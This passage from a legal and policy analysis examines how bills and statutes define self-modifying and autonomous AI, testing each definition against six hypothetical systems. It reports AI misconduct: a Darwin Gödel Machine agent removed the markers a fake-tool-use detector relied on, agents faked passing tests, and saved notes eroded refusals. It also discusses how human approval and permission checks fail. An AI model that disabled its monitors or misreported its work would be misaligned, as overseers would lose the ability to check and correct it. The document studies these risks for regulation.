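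The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have not sped up in the same way, doubling relative to the experts' scores about every 14.6 months since 2023. So models are rapidly getting faster at reaching a good result, while the best result they can reach is improving more slowly. A forecast of runaway self-improvement would depend heavily on which trend it used.

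The tasks were also tidier than real research, because people had chosen the problems, feedback was quick, and results were easy to check. *rTaste* (2026), a study of agents that choose for themselves what to test, cites earlier work in which research agents often failed to finish experiments or reported results that didn't match their code. Even defining a good choice is hard. When Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, it estimated that human researchers would agree with the test's preferred answers only 77% of the time.

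TasteVal shows that once people have set a problem and a way to score the answers, AI systems can do the rest of the experimental work, and the best of them use less computing time than leading human experts. It therefore doesn't show that a model could run an AI laboratory.

### Goals and controls

Some of an agent's goals are in its written instructions, some are in agent code that scores its work, and some exist only as tendencies that training has left in the weights. Its controls are just as scattered, and include permission settings, the logs people use to check what it did, and the means of stopping it. An agent can change any of these that are in files it can edit. Goals and controls are therefore a different kind of layer from memory, code and weights, which are the places where a change to a goal or control can happen.

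The Darwin Gödel Machine produced an example by accident. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that the model inside their agents sometimes faked the use of a tool. For example, it might write that all its tests had passed when it hadn't run any. The researchers asked the system to evolve an agent that didn't do this. To detect fakes, their code added markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool.

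One agent reached a perfect score after only two rounds of changes by removing the markers the detector looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone. The underlying problem was still there. The agent didn't need any desire to escape oversight to do this, because disabling the detector raised its score. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this sort of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

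Ordinary users can give agents similar powers. In May 2026, ClawHub, a registry of OpenClaw skills, reviewed a self-evolution package called *Openclaw Soul* (2026) without running it. ClawHub warned that the package makes lasting changes to an agent's behaviour, memory and permissions, and advised people to choose conservative permissions before installing it.

### Six test systems

A law on self-modifying AI would have to deal sensibly with systems as different as these:

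- System A is a video site's recommender. Every night, a fixed procedure that engineers wrote retrains it on the day's clicks.
- System B is a personal assistant that keeps notes for later sessions. It can't edit its instructions, code or weights.
- System C is a coding agent that rewrites its own tools and agent code, like the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its weights stay fixed.
- System D is a model that writes its own training data and updates its weights, like SEAL.
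- System E is a laboratory's most advanced model, which does most of the research on its successor. People approve each stage before the next begins.
- System F manages a company's servers. The files that hold its goals and its shutdown controls are on one of those servers, so it can edit them, though it may never do so.

System A is the hardest to call self-modifying because it has no part in deciding how its weights change each night. System D, by contrast, writes the material used to change its own weights.

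### Why deeper changes are not always more dangerous

*ai self modification amplifies risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the ability of AI to rewrite its own code as a tipping point. A law that drew the line at that layer would cover C but not B.

But a shallow change can do more harm than a deep one. A changes its weights every night, but it can only choose which videos to show. That can cause harm, but of a kind its owners can anticipate. B only keeps notes, but notes alone made Shao and colleagues' coding agent stop refusing almost half of the harmful requests it had turned down before. If B can also send email and move money, it can do damage in many more ways than A.

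Shao and colleagues also found problems at other layers. Models became less safe after training on data they had generated, and in the runs tracked over time, their safety kept declining as training continued. Agents that made and reused their own tools introduced possible security flaws in more than 76% of cases. These results come from different tests, so we can't use them to rank the layers by danger, but they suggest that a regulator couldn't safely ignore any of them.

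How dangerous a system is also depends on where it runs. Zhang and colleagues ran their self-rewriting agents in isolated environments with strict time limits and kept a record of every version. An OpenClaw agent makes shallower changes to itself, but it may do so on a computer that holds its owner's emails and passwords. C would be far more dangerous on that computer than in the laboratory, even if it changed itself in the same ways.

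The boundaries between the layers are also easy to cross. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that trains the weights or rewrites the software around the model. So C could turn into D by writing a training script, if it had access to its own weights and enough computing power. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it for later work. B could turn into F even more easily. In OpenClaw, the guidelines are in the same folder as the memory, so a single permission setting could separate an assistant that takes notes from one that can rewrite its own goals.

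A more capable system may also make changes that are harder to notice. When Fan and colleagues' smaller models edited their own weights, they mostly broke themselves, an obvious failure. The larger model's first successful edit changed the two matrices it touched by less than 1%, and the model kept working normally. A regulator who judged changes by their size would have focused on the smaller models and overlooked the larger one.

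E fits the layers least well. The model doing the research never changes, and people approve every stage, yet the result could be a far more capable system with entirely new weights. The value of the approvals depends on how well the people giving them can judge the work. Judging it will get harder if the model designs better experiments than they do, as the best model in TasteVal did on some tasks. If they accept whatever it recommends, E is much like D, but slower and on a far larger scale.

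## How bills and statutes define it

Few laws or bills define self-modification directly. Most cover it through a related concept, such as adaptation, automated research or the amount of computing power used for a model. Which of the six test systems would need permission depends on the concept used, and some of the results are strange.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The preamble describes adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system change while in use.

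Because of the word "may", a system counts as AI whether or not it adapts. A legislature could borrow the idea of adaptiveness and require a licence for every system that adapts. System A, the video recommender, would then need a licence because it learns from viewers' clicks every night, but System E would not, because the model doing the research stays the same while it builds a successor.

Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. It doesn't matter who or what made the change, so an agent's own edit could count, whether shallow or deep.

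However, the Act requires conformity assessments only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A coding agent that rewrites itself at a software company doesn't need one, so there is no initial assessment to compare its changes with. The definition also applies only after a change, so it can be used to decide when a system needs a new assessment (unless the provider planned the change in advance), but not which systems need permission before first use.

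### The British draft

ControlAI's draft bill has a very broad definition and a narrower one. The broad one, in section 2, defines an AI system as anything "capable of adapting its behaviour" to inputs or its environment "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". This covers all six test systems. It also covers a chatbot whose weights, code and memory never change, because nobody specified its answer to every question. This breadth does little harm by itself, because the draft doesn't make running an AI system an offence.

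Section 6 defines "automated AI research and development" as the objective of enabling AI systems with "material autonomy" to do AI research "to a substantial extent". Its examples include designing and testing AI systems "or their components", generating training data, and changing "feedback, reward or self-correction mechanisms". Section 14 makes it a crime to engage in such work intentionally, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

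A system has material autonomy, roughly, if it influences the aims or methods of the research and no person approved them before each important stage. C and D come under section 6, but E does not, because people approve every stage. A student who ran a small copy of the Darwin Gödel Machine could therefore be committing a serious crime, while a laboratory could lawfully hand most of the research on its next model to its current one if people approved each stage. Section 6 also requires the objective to make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible, which might protect the student, but it is unclear whether that test applies to each project or to automated research in general.

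The draft also contains mistakes. The definition of material autonomy refers to its own subsection instead of the one before. More seriously, the draft is apparently meant to require a vote in Parliament each time the Home Secretary adds a new kind of prohibited research, but it attaches that requirement to the wrong subsection. Under the literal wording, the default procedure would apply, and a new prohibition would stand unless either House voted it down. British courts can correct obvious drafting errors, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), but Lord Nicholls warned in that case that they may hold back when a law imposes punishment.

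No one has confirmed whether the bill before Parliament uses the same words. MPs can present a Ten Minute Rule bill without publishing its text, which often appears only shortly before second reading. Sobel told MPs that superintelligence could improve and copy itself, but the draft's definition mentions neither ability. Its test is whether a system could seriously damage national security by overpowering or getting round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

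### Khanna's summary

Khanna's ban on models that recursively improve themselves, or change their own goals or controls, contains several ambiguous words, at least as Stan reports it.

If "model" means only the weights, the ban doesn't cover C, which rewrites only its agent code. But the Darwin Gödel Machine showed that better code alone can make the same model far more capable. "Recursively" suggests a chain of improvements, so a system that improved itself once might be exempt. E might also be exempt because it improves a successor rather than itself, although most people in the field use "recursive self-improvement" to mean improving a successor.

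F shows a different problem, because it can edit its goals and shutdown controls, but the ban covers only models that actually change them. Its owner could run it lawfully for a year and then find that one overnight edit had made it a prohibited system. A rule requiring permission in advance has to cover what a system can change. But that would include any agent with full access to the computer that holds its own files, as many OpenClaw agents have. Khanna's bill may resolve some of this when he publishes it.

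### The California bills

Focal News explained recursive self-improvement in two ways on the same day. One article described AI "that can improve itself without human intervention", and another "the process by which AI models build future AI models". E fits only the second description. The difference could determine whether State Senator McNerney's moratorium, apparently SB 11, would require a laboratory to stop its main research programme. Press reports do not make clear which meaning the bill uses.

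SB 27 avoids much of the difficulty by restricting particular uses of particular models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe a waiting period that would start whenever a developer last changed a frontier model's weights. During that time, the developer could train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model internally to automate frontier AI research, or use the model's output to materially improve frontier architectures or training processes. (Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.)

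The waiting period would apply only to models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, and to developers that had trained one and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. The bill does not yet set the length of the period. Whether the period restarts would depend on which layer of a system changes. If D were a frontier model that updated its weights every night, the period would restart every night and the laboratory could never use D for this research, but it would not restart if C rewrote its agent code every night. Lifland and colleagues like the definition but find it "somewhat vague", and think the state may need something more specific to enforce it.

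In Mowshowitz's reading, AB 1 uses the term for a milder purpose, to name one of the risks that developers must assess before internal use and release. A developer unsure whether its project counted could include it in the assessment, so a broad definition would create some paperwork for it.

A reporting law can fail if its definitions are too narrow. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether developers had to report any of the past year's incidents under SB 53, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The law's definition of catastrophic risk helps explain why. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, it covers a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The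 attack on Hugging Face involved a loss of control, but that alone doesn't meet the definition. AB 1 would require developers to report incidents like it.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

In their summary, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities at or above human level across a broad range of tasks. The definition also covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

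The reference to modification closes a loophole that would let a developer sell a model and leave customers to add the agent code that makes it superintelligent. But the summary doesn't specify who would make the modification, or how much time and money it could take and still count as easy. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to improve its agents, and experts might disagree about whether that is easy.

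The ability test could already cover some products. OpenAI released a model called Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the legislation. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, which is close to the summary's test.

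The bill itself, S. 5493, is broader than the summary. Del Schlangen reported in Reason magazine in November that it mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. Instead, it would ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, starting with the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, inside a company or outside it.

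Schlangen objects that this would outlaw AI that laboratories already have. He cites the sponsors' press release, in which they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list of traits, so his objection would stand even if the sponsors deleted the words about easy modification.

A press release isn't law, and a court could decide that a system automates AI research only if it does all of the research. Today's models don't, since people still chose the problems in tests such as TasteVal. But the ban also covers a system that "greatly accelerates" the research, and there is stronger evidence that today's models do that. Schlangen cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the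 company used AI in its research. He acknowledges that people could argue over whether a doubling is "great".

Even if the sponsors want to stop today's leading laboratories, as the bill's pause on advanced AI development suggests, that doesn't justify the ban on possession, which could make a criminal of anyone who had downloaded a sufficiently capable model. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to S. 5493, but a bill limited to recursive self-improvement would need to define it, and S. 5493 doesn't.

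### The six systems under each definition

The table applies these definitions to the test systems. "Depends on model" means that the answer depends on the ability of the underlying model, regardless of how the system modifies itself.

| Definition | A: retrained nightly | B: keeps notes | C: rewrites its code | D: retrains itself | E: builds its successor | F: can edit its controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
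| EU Act: adaptiveness, if a licence depended on it | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU Act: substantial modification | No | No | No | No | No | Unclear |
| ControlAI draft: AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ControlAI draft: automated AI research | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Khanna's summary | No | No | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Only after an edit |
| Focal News: improves itself without human intervention | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | No |
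| Focal News: AI models build future AI models | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No |
| SB 27: waiting period | No | No | Only in a large developer's AI research | Only in a large developer's AI research | Yes | No |
| Sanders-Casar: superintelligence | No | Depends on model | Depends on model | Depends on model | Depends on model | Depends on model |
| Sanders-Casar: ability to speed up AI research | No | Depends on model | Depends on model | Depends on model | Yes | Depends on model |

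The rule is meant to cover systems that could move beyond the range in which they were tested and then do serious harm, so it should cover E and F and leave out A. Whether it covers B, C and D should depend on how capable they are and what they can reach.

Three of the definitions wrongly include A, because its weights change every night without anyone stepping in. An exception for fixed training procedures would exclude it.

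ControlAI's definition of an AI system covers everything, including B. The Sanders-Casar tests could ban B because its model would be good at AI research, even if B only books restaurants. Leaving B out can also be a mistake, because saved notes can weaken an agent's refusals and a similar assistant might have access to its owner's bank account. The EU Act at least factors in what a system is for, but none of the definitions is based on which accounts and computers the system can reach.

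C and D show that the British draft is too broad and SB 27 too narrow. The British draft could cover a harmless experiment on an isolated computer, while SB 27 leaves out the same software when a smaller company runs it, even on the open internet. The EU's modification rule covers neither system unless someone puts it to a high-risk use.

Four definitions don't cover E, the process that worries legislators most. Two exclude it because people approve the work, and the two EU definitions exclude it because the researching model never changes. F falls outside almost all the definitions. Khanna's ban applies to it too late, and the EU's modification rule could apply only if F had already made an unplanned edit and were a high-risk system, perhaps because it helped keep critical infrastructure safe.

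### Five ways to draft, and how to avoid them

A definition by mechanism names the parts that a system changes. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026), which is about the duties of company directors, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can "modify the mechanisms by which it improves itself", with lasting results. This excludes an agent that only corrects its plan during a task. Inspectors could check much of this by examining the code and which files the system can edit. But a developer could have one agent propose changes and another program make them, as already happens in SEAL.

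A definition by effect would defeat that trick because it depends only on whether the system became more capable. But it is hard to decide how large a gain should count. Under ControlAI's draft, an improvement in a dangerous skill is "material" if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase, but experts may disagree. A developer could release many improvements, each too small to count, or choose tests on which the gain looked small. Even an honest developer might not know that it needed permission until it had trained the system and measured the result.

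Other definitions depend on the absence of human approval, as those in the British draft and SB 53 partly do. The easiest way to avoid meeting these definitions is to pay someone to approve everything. That person might understand none of it, so legislators would have to specify how much understanding approval requires.

Computing power gives the clearest line because the threshold is a number, 10^25 operations. But Lifland and colleagues describe several ways around SB 27's thresholds. A laboratory could do its research with smaller models, which are exempt. They think a new model just under the limit could probably outperform the older, larger models that a waiting period of several months would leave available. Developers could also choose how to count their operations, or let start-ups do the research and then obtain the results. Small edits to weights, like those in Fan and colleagues'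 experiments, would fall outside the thresholds without any workaround.

The last approach is a list that a regulator keeps up to date. In 2024, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amending SB 1047, which Newsom later vetoed, to let a state body revise the definition of a covered model from 2027. *AI Worker Protection*, a proposed ballot initiative filed with the California Attorney General's office, would have a commission set a capability threshold using "objective, measurable criteria". SB 53 has no such arrangement, though an agency reports each year on whether the law is out of date. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law because it "lacks updateability".

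Developers can avoid a list by doing something that isn't on it yet. Drug law has had this problem for decades, because chemists can slightly alter a banned molecule and sell the result. In 1986 the United States Congress responded by covering chemicals "substantially similar" to the listed ones. That made the law harder to avoid but its scope less certain, and most repairs to the other four approaches have the same effect. A legislature can accept a good deal of uncertainty in a reporting rule, but less when it creates a crime.

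### Why a crime needs tighter wording

American courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague. This doctrine, called void for vagueness, is based on the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a criminal law must be clear enough for ordinary people to understand what it prohibits, and must guard against arbitrary enforcement. The Court is less strict about economic regulation. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), it explained that businesses can consult the law in advance and may be able to ask a regulator what it means, and that unclear rules do less harm when the penalties are civil. A court might therefore uphold wording in SB 27, which has only civil penalties, that it would strike down in the Sanders-Casar bill, under which people could go to prison for 20 years.

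*Johnson v. United States* (2015) suggests a legal risk for that bill. The Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law about crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and decide whether it was risky enough. The Sanders-Casar definition would require a similar guess about what a system could do after a modification nobody had made.

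The comparison isn't exact, because the Court also said that juries can judge the risk in what a defendant actually did, and an AI case would involve a real system to examine. Experts could modify a copy and report the result. But that evidence would come at trial, and the developer needs the answer before building the system.

For deployment, Khanna's summary requires that the defendant acted knowingly. The Supreme Court noted in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a case about the "substantially similar" drugs, that such a requirement reduces concerns about vagueness. Courts can also narrow an unclear law instead of striking it down. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited a vague fraud offence to bribes and kickbacks. If it did the same to a ban on recursive self-improvement, the ban might cover only the clearest case, a system that redesigns itself with no people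 involved, and E would again fall outside it.

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain, forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held that the article also requires crimes to be clearly defined. People must be able to tell from the wording of a law, if necessary with the help of court decisions, what would make them liable.

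This standard still allows broad terms. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager challenged his conviction for selling medicines unlawfully. French courts had disagreed about whether products like his, which included vitamin C, were medicines. He lost, partly because people in business must take special care over the risks of their trade and can get legal advice. An AI company with a legal department would probably lose too. A student running C at home would have a stronger case but a limited remedy, since British courts can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention but can't strike it down.

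### Can a regulator supply the precision?

Supporters of a broad law can reply that the details belong in regulations. Parliament or Congress would state the general idea, and a regulator would specify the numbers and techniques, such as "any system that can write to its own weights". Developers could read the regulations before they started work. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court let the Attorney General temporarily add drugs to the criminal schedules because Congress had set limits on that power.

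This works only if the regulations settle the question. Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary could set thresholds for a material improvement in a dangerous skill, but crossing one would be evidence of such an improvement, "not conclusive evidence". A developer that stayed below every threshold could therefore still face prosecution. The draft also lets a minister decide which new kinds of research could lead to life imprisonment, a choice many legislators would want to make themselves.

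With advance rulings, a developer would describe its system to the regulator, which would say whether it needed a licence. In the United States, due process generally prevents the government from convicting people for conduct that its officials told them was lawful, as the Supreme Court held in *Raley v. Ohio* (1959). English courts can stop an unfair prosecution, but English law has no general defence of this kind, so a British Act should say that rulings bind prosecutors.

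A ruling describes a system only as it is on one day. If C writes itself a training script after the regulator rules on it, it may become D, and the ruling could be out of date by the time anyone reads it. The regulator could deal with this by ruling on what the system has permission to change, since those permissions stay the same until a person alters them. If the system can edit the permissions too, it resembles F and should need a licence anyway.

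Regulations and rulings are most useful if the crime is narrow. A law could use a broad definition to decide which developers must notify the regulator, with civil penalties for those who don't. It could reserve prison for people who deploy a system without a licence after the regulator has told them in writing that it needs one. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the defendant received the notice and deployed anyway, and the jury would not have to decide what recursive self-improvement means. But a developer who stayed hidden from the regulator would never receive a notice, and so could not commit the crime.

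## What counts as fully autonomous

The rule targets AI that acts without human direction, so it needs a measure of how much direction a system gets. Autonomy can be defined as the share of decisions a system makes without a person. If a coding agent makes 200 decisions while fixing a website and its user has to approve 150 of them, its autonomy is 25%. If the user turns off the approval requests, the same agent, with the same weights and tools, has 100% autonomy on the same job.

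People change this setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause.

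The share is a crude measure because it counts every decision equally. In the same research, only 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's developer interface seemed irreversible, so a person could approve 99% of an agent's actions and still miss every one that couldn't be undone.

The share also leaves out who chose the goal. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, the freedom to choose the means, which the user gives to the agent. It counts an AI as fully autonomous if it can make and carry out decisions without human approval, even if a person set the goal.

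### Three scales

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work to the levels of driving automation, which show that a scale can support regulation. But agents do many kinds of work rather than a single, familiar task like driving, and three scales from 2025 define full autonomy in three different ways.

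Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade systems by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths, picks tools, and decides when to continue. At the highest level, which is fully autonomous, it writes and runs new code. They would forbid systems at this level because a system free to run any code it writes might override human control, and they see many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

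Read literally, the top level covers ordinary coding agents, because they write and run code. It would also cover System C, even if people supervised it closely. Mitchell and colleagues' text is narrower than their scale because it refers to code "beyond predefined constraints", but a law would have to specify those constraints.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead grade agents by the role left for the user:

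1. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action.
5. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but nothing else.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from its ability. A developer could make a highly capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple calculator program run unattended. They accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they would not forbid it. They think it could be justified in a sealed test environment, or where human involvement would make the results worse.

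The "user" in this scale can be another AI, however. An agent that gets all its approvals from a second agent could be at level 4 with no person involved. A law that used this scale would have to require a human approver.

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) use three levels of autonomy from 1990: achieving set objectives, adapting to a changing environment, and developing new objectives. They call an AI fully autonomous if it can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They would permanently forbid such AI because it could threaten humanity's existence if it replaced its original goal with a harmful one.

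This ban is much narrower than Mitchell and colleagues'. A coding agent that writes and runs programs overnight for a job its owner gave it is at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, and also at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale if the owner can only watch or switch it off. Adewumi and colleagues wouldn't call it fully autonomous, because the owner chose the objective. But they also see danger below full autonomy, since they regard weapons that merely adapt to their environment as an existential threat if nobody responsible oversees them.

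### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose using their scale for certification, which would suit a regulator better than a ban. An outside body would issue each agent an autonomy certificate, which sets the highest level at which it may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. The outside body would then run its own tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it.

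The proposed test is flawed because it measures how much help an agent needs, not how much its design requires it to ask for. Testers would first run the agent with no help, then increase human involvement until it reached a target score. An agent that reached the target alone would count as level 5. A capable agent that always waited for approval could therefore fail to get a level 4 certificate because it performed well, which contradicts Feng and colleagues' own principle that autonomy and ability are separate.

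Users can also turn off safeguards that the developer certified. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of the tool's users had at some point turned off its permission checks or told it not to ask again about certain commands. A certificate would mean little unless the developer locked the setting or the law also applied to users.

### "Independently" and "material autonomy"

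The British draft doesn't use a scale. It has two separate tests, one for dangerous skills and one for research.

Section 5 lists skills, such as breaking into computer networks, that count only if a system has them "independently". In ordinary English, that word could cover most agents on sale. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Under the more exact definition in section 5(4), a system has a skill independently if it could use it while human involvement was "nominal or perfunctory", or while people only supplied resources, followed the system's directions, or otherwise lacked meaningful control over the material steps. Someone who types in passwords because the agent told them to would not have meaningful control.

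This test depends on what the system could do, not how the developer currently uses it. If an agent could break into a network alone, making it ask permission during evaluation doesn't change the result. That is sensible, because the next user might turn the requests off. But it is unclear what counts as part of the system. If it includes agent code that always stops and waits for a person, the agent can't act alone, and a court would have to decide whether that person's involvement was nominal.

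The test for material autonomy, in section 6(3), depends instead on whether a person actually approved the aims and methods of the research "in advance of each material stage". The draft does not define a material stage. A stage could be a year's research programme, a single experiment or one change to the code, so a laboratory might need three approvals a year or hundreds a day.

Section 6(3) also lacks section 5(4)'s exclusion of nominal approval. A defence lawyer could argue that the drafters knew how to exclude it and chose not to here. The prosecution could reply that clicking "yes" without reading a plan isn't approving it. Since the offence carries a possible life sentence, a court might well resolve the doubt in the defendant's favour.

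Even real approvals might not be enough to avoid the offence, because it concerns the objective of enabling AI systems to do research with material autonomy. A laboratory running System E could approve every stage today and still be at risk if it was trying to build a model that would no longer need approval.

### 400 approvals a day

Suppose an agent working on a better coding model asks one researcher for 400 approvals in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. If those approvals cover all the agent's decisions, a simple count of the decisions it makes without approval would put its autonomy at zero.

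Seventy-two seconds is long enough to consider a request to run some tests, but not to judge a new training method. Reviewers also get worse as they tire. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The researcher in the example would reach 50 requests after an hour. If she did no better than the testers, she would approve about 19 of every 20 dangerous commands in the remaining seven hours.

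An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was using these results to justify making the check the default. The testers also had no real project to protect, and people may be more careful with their own work. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a separate experiment, also found that people approve actions that go beyond the task. Among participants who had written their own permission rules, agents carried out 148 such actions, and the participants had personally approved 133 of them.

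People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This suggests that reviewing one plan may give a person more control than reviewing 400 commands, though it doesn't prove that users are careless, since most single actions are probably safe. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often than new users do, even though they approve fewer actions in advance.

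Whether the researcher is in control therefore depends on what she approved. If she read the agent's plan in the morning, changed the experiment and approved the revised plan, and the 400 requests only carried it out, then she approved the aims and methods. The agent would not have material autonomy, even if she barely looked at the requests. If there was no plan, and the research took shape through 400 single-line commands, she approved every step but perhaps never the aims or methods. Her control would then be nominal, and a court could find that the agent had material autonomy.

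A law that required a person to approve every command could make matters worse if developers replaced a working automated check with a tired employee. Under section 6(3), only approval by a natural person counts.

### What a court would need to see

Reed and colleagues cite an argument that people can be held accountable only if they have knowledge and the ability to control what happens. A court would need evidence of both.

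To decide whether the researcher knew what she was approving, the court would need to see what was on her screen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval requests in current products show a raw command on a single line. Even a short command can hide a lot. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code is inside. To decide whether she had control, the court would need to know whether she had the expertise and authority to refuse, whether the agent stopped when she refused, and whether her employer penalised her for slowing it down.

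The pattern of approvals could also help show whether the reviewer was in control. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same, or that don't grow when the work becomes more complex. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. Planted errors are probably the best evidence, because a high approval rate could just mean that the agent was good. If the company planted 20 bad requests and the researcher caught one, it would struggle to argue that she was in control. Timing is easier to fake, since a company could make the "approve" button wait 30 seconds.

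Most of this evidence would exist only if the company had collected it. The prosecution would have to prove that nobody properly approved the research, so a company with no records could be harder to convict than one whose records showed an employee approving it without checking. The law would therefore need to require companies to keep logs and run planted-error tests, and to penalise those that didn't.

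### Open-ended systems

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines superintelligence partly by the ability to work autonomously for long periods "in open-ended environments". It doesn't define "autonomously" or "open-ended".

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) gives a precise definition of open-ended systems, though not of open-ended environments. By its definition, a system is open-ended to an observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable. Let *L*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting the system's *T*th output after seeing the first *t*.

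- The outputs are novel if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later output *T*′ for which *L*(*t*, *T*′) > *L*(*t*, *T*). Whatever the observer has seen so far, something harder to predict is always coming.
- They are learnable if *L*(*t*′, *T*) < *L*(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*. Seeing more of the earlier outputs always makes a given later one easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the novelty test, because once the observer has learned the overall pattern of the noise, there is nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated kinds of noise, it stays surprising but isn't learnable, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. A system that keeps inventing aircraft could be both novel and learnable to an engineering student, but a mouse could never learn from the designs, and an alien expert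 might find nothing new in them.

This is useful in research, where scientists can choose an observer and a period to study. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as open-ended because human experts could learn from its play while it kept finding new ways to win. They also discuss an agent, trained on a huge range of simulated tasks, that was open-ended for only about a month before its new abilities began to level off.

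A statute could specify the observer, as patent law does by judging obviousness from the viewpoint of a person skilled in the field. It would still have to set a time period, because no finite test can show that surprises will continue forever. The definition also has little to do with danger. It includes AlphaGo, which only plays a board game, and excludes a system that breaks into computers the same way every time.

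Hughes and colleagues point out that if a system's outputs became too complex for people to understand, it would no longer be learnable, and so no longer open-ended to a human observer. A licensing law based on their definition could therefore stop applying to a system just when people could no longer follow what it was doing.

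## What counts as deployment

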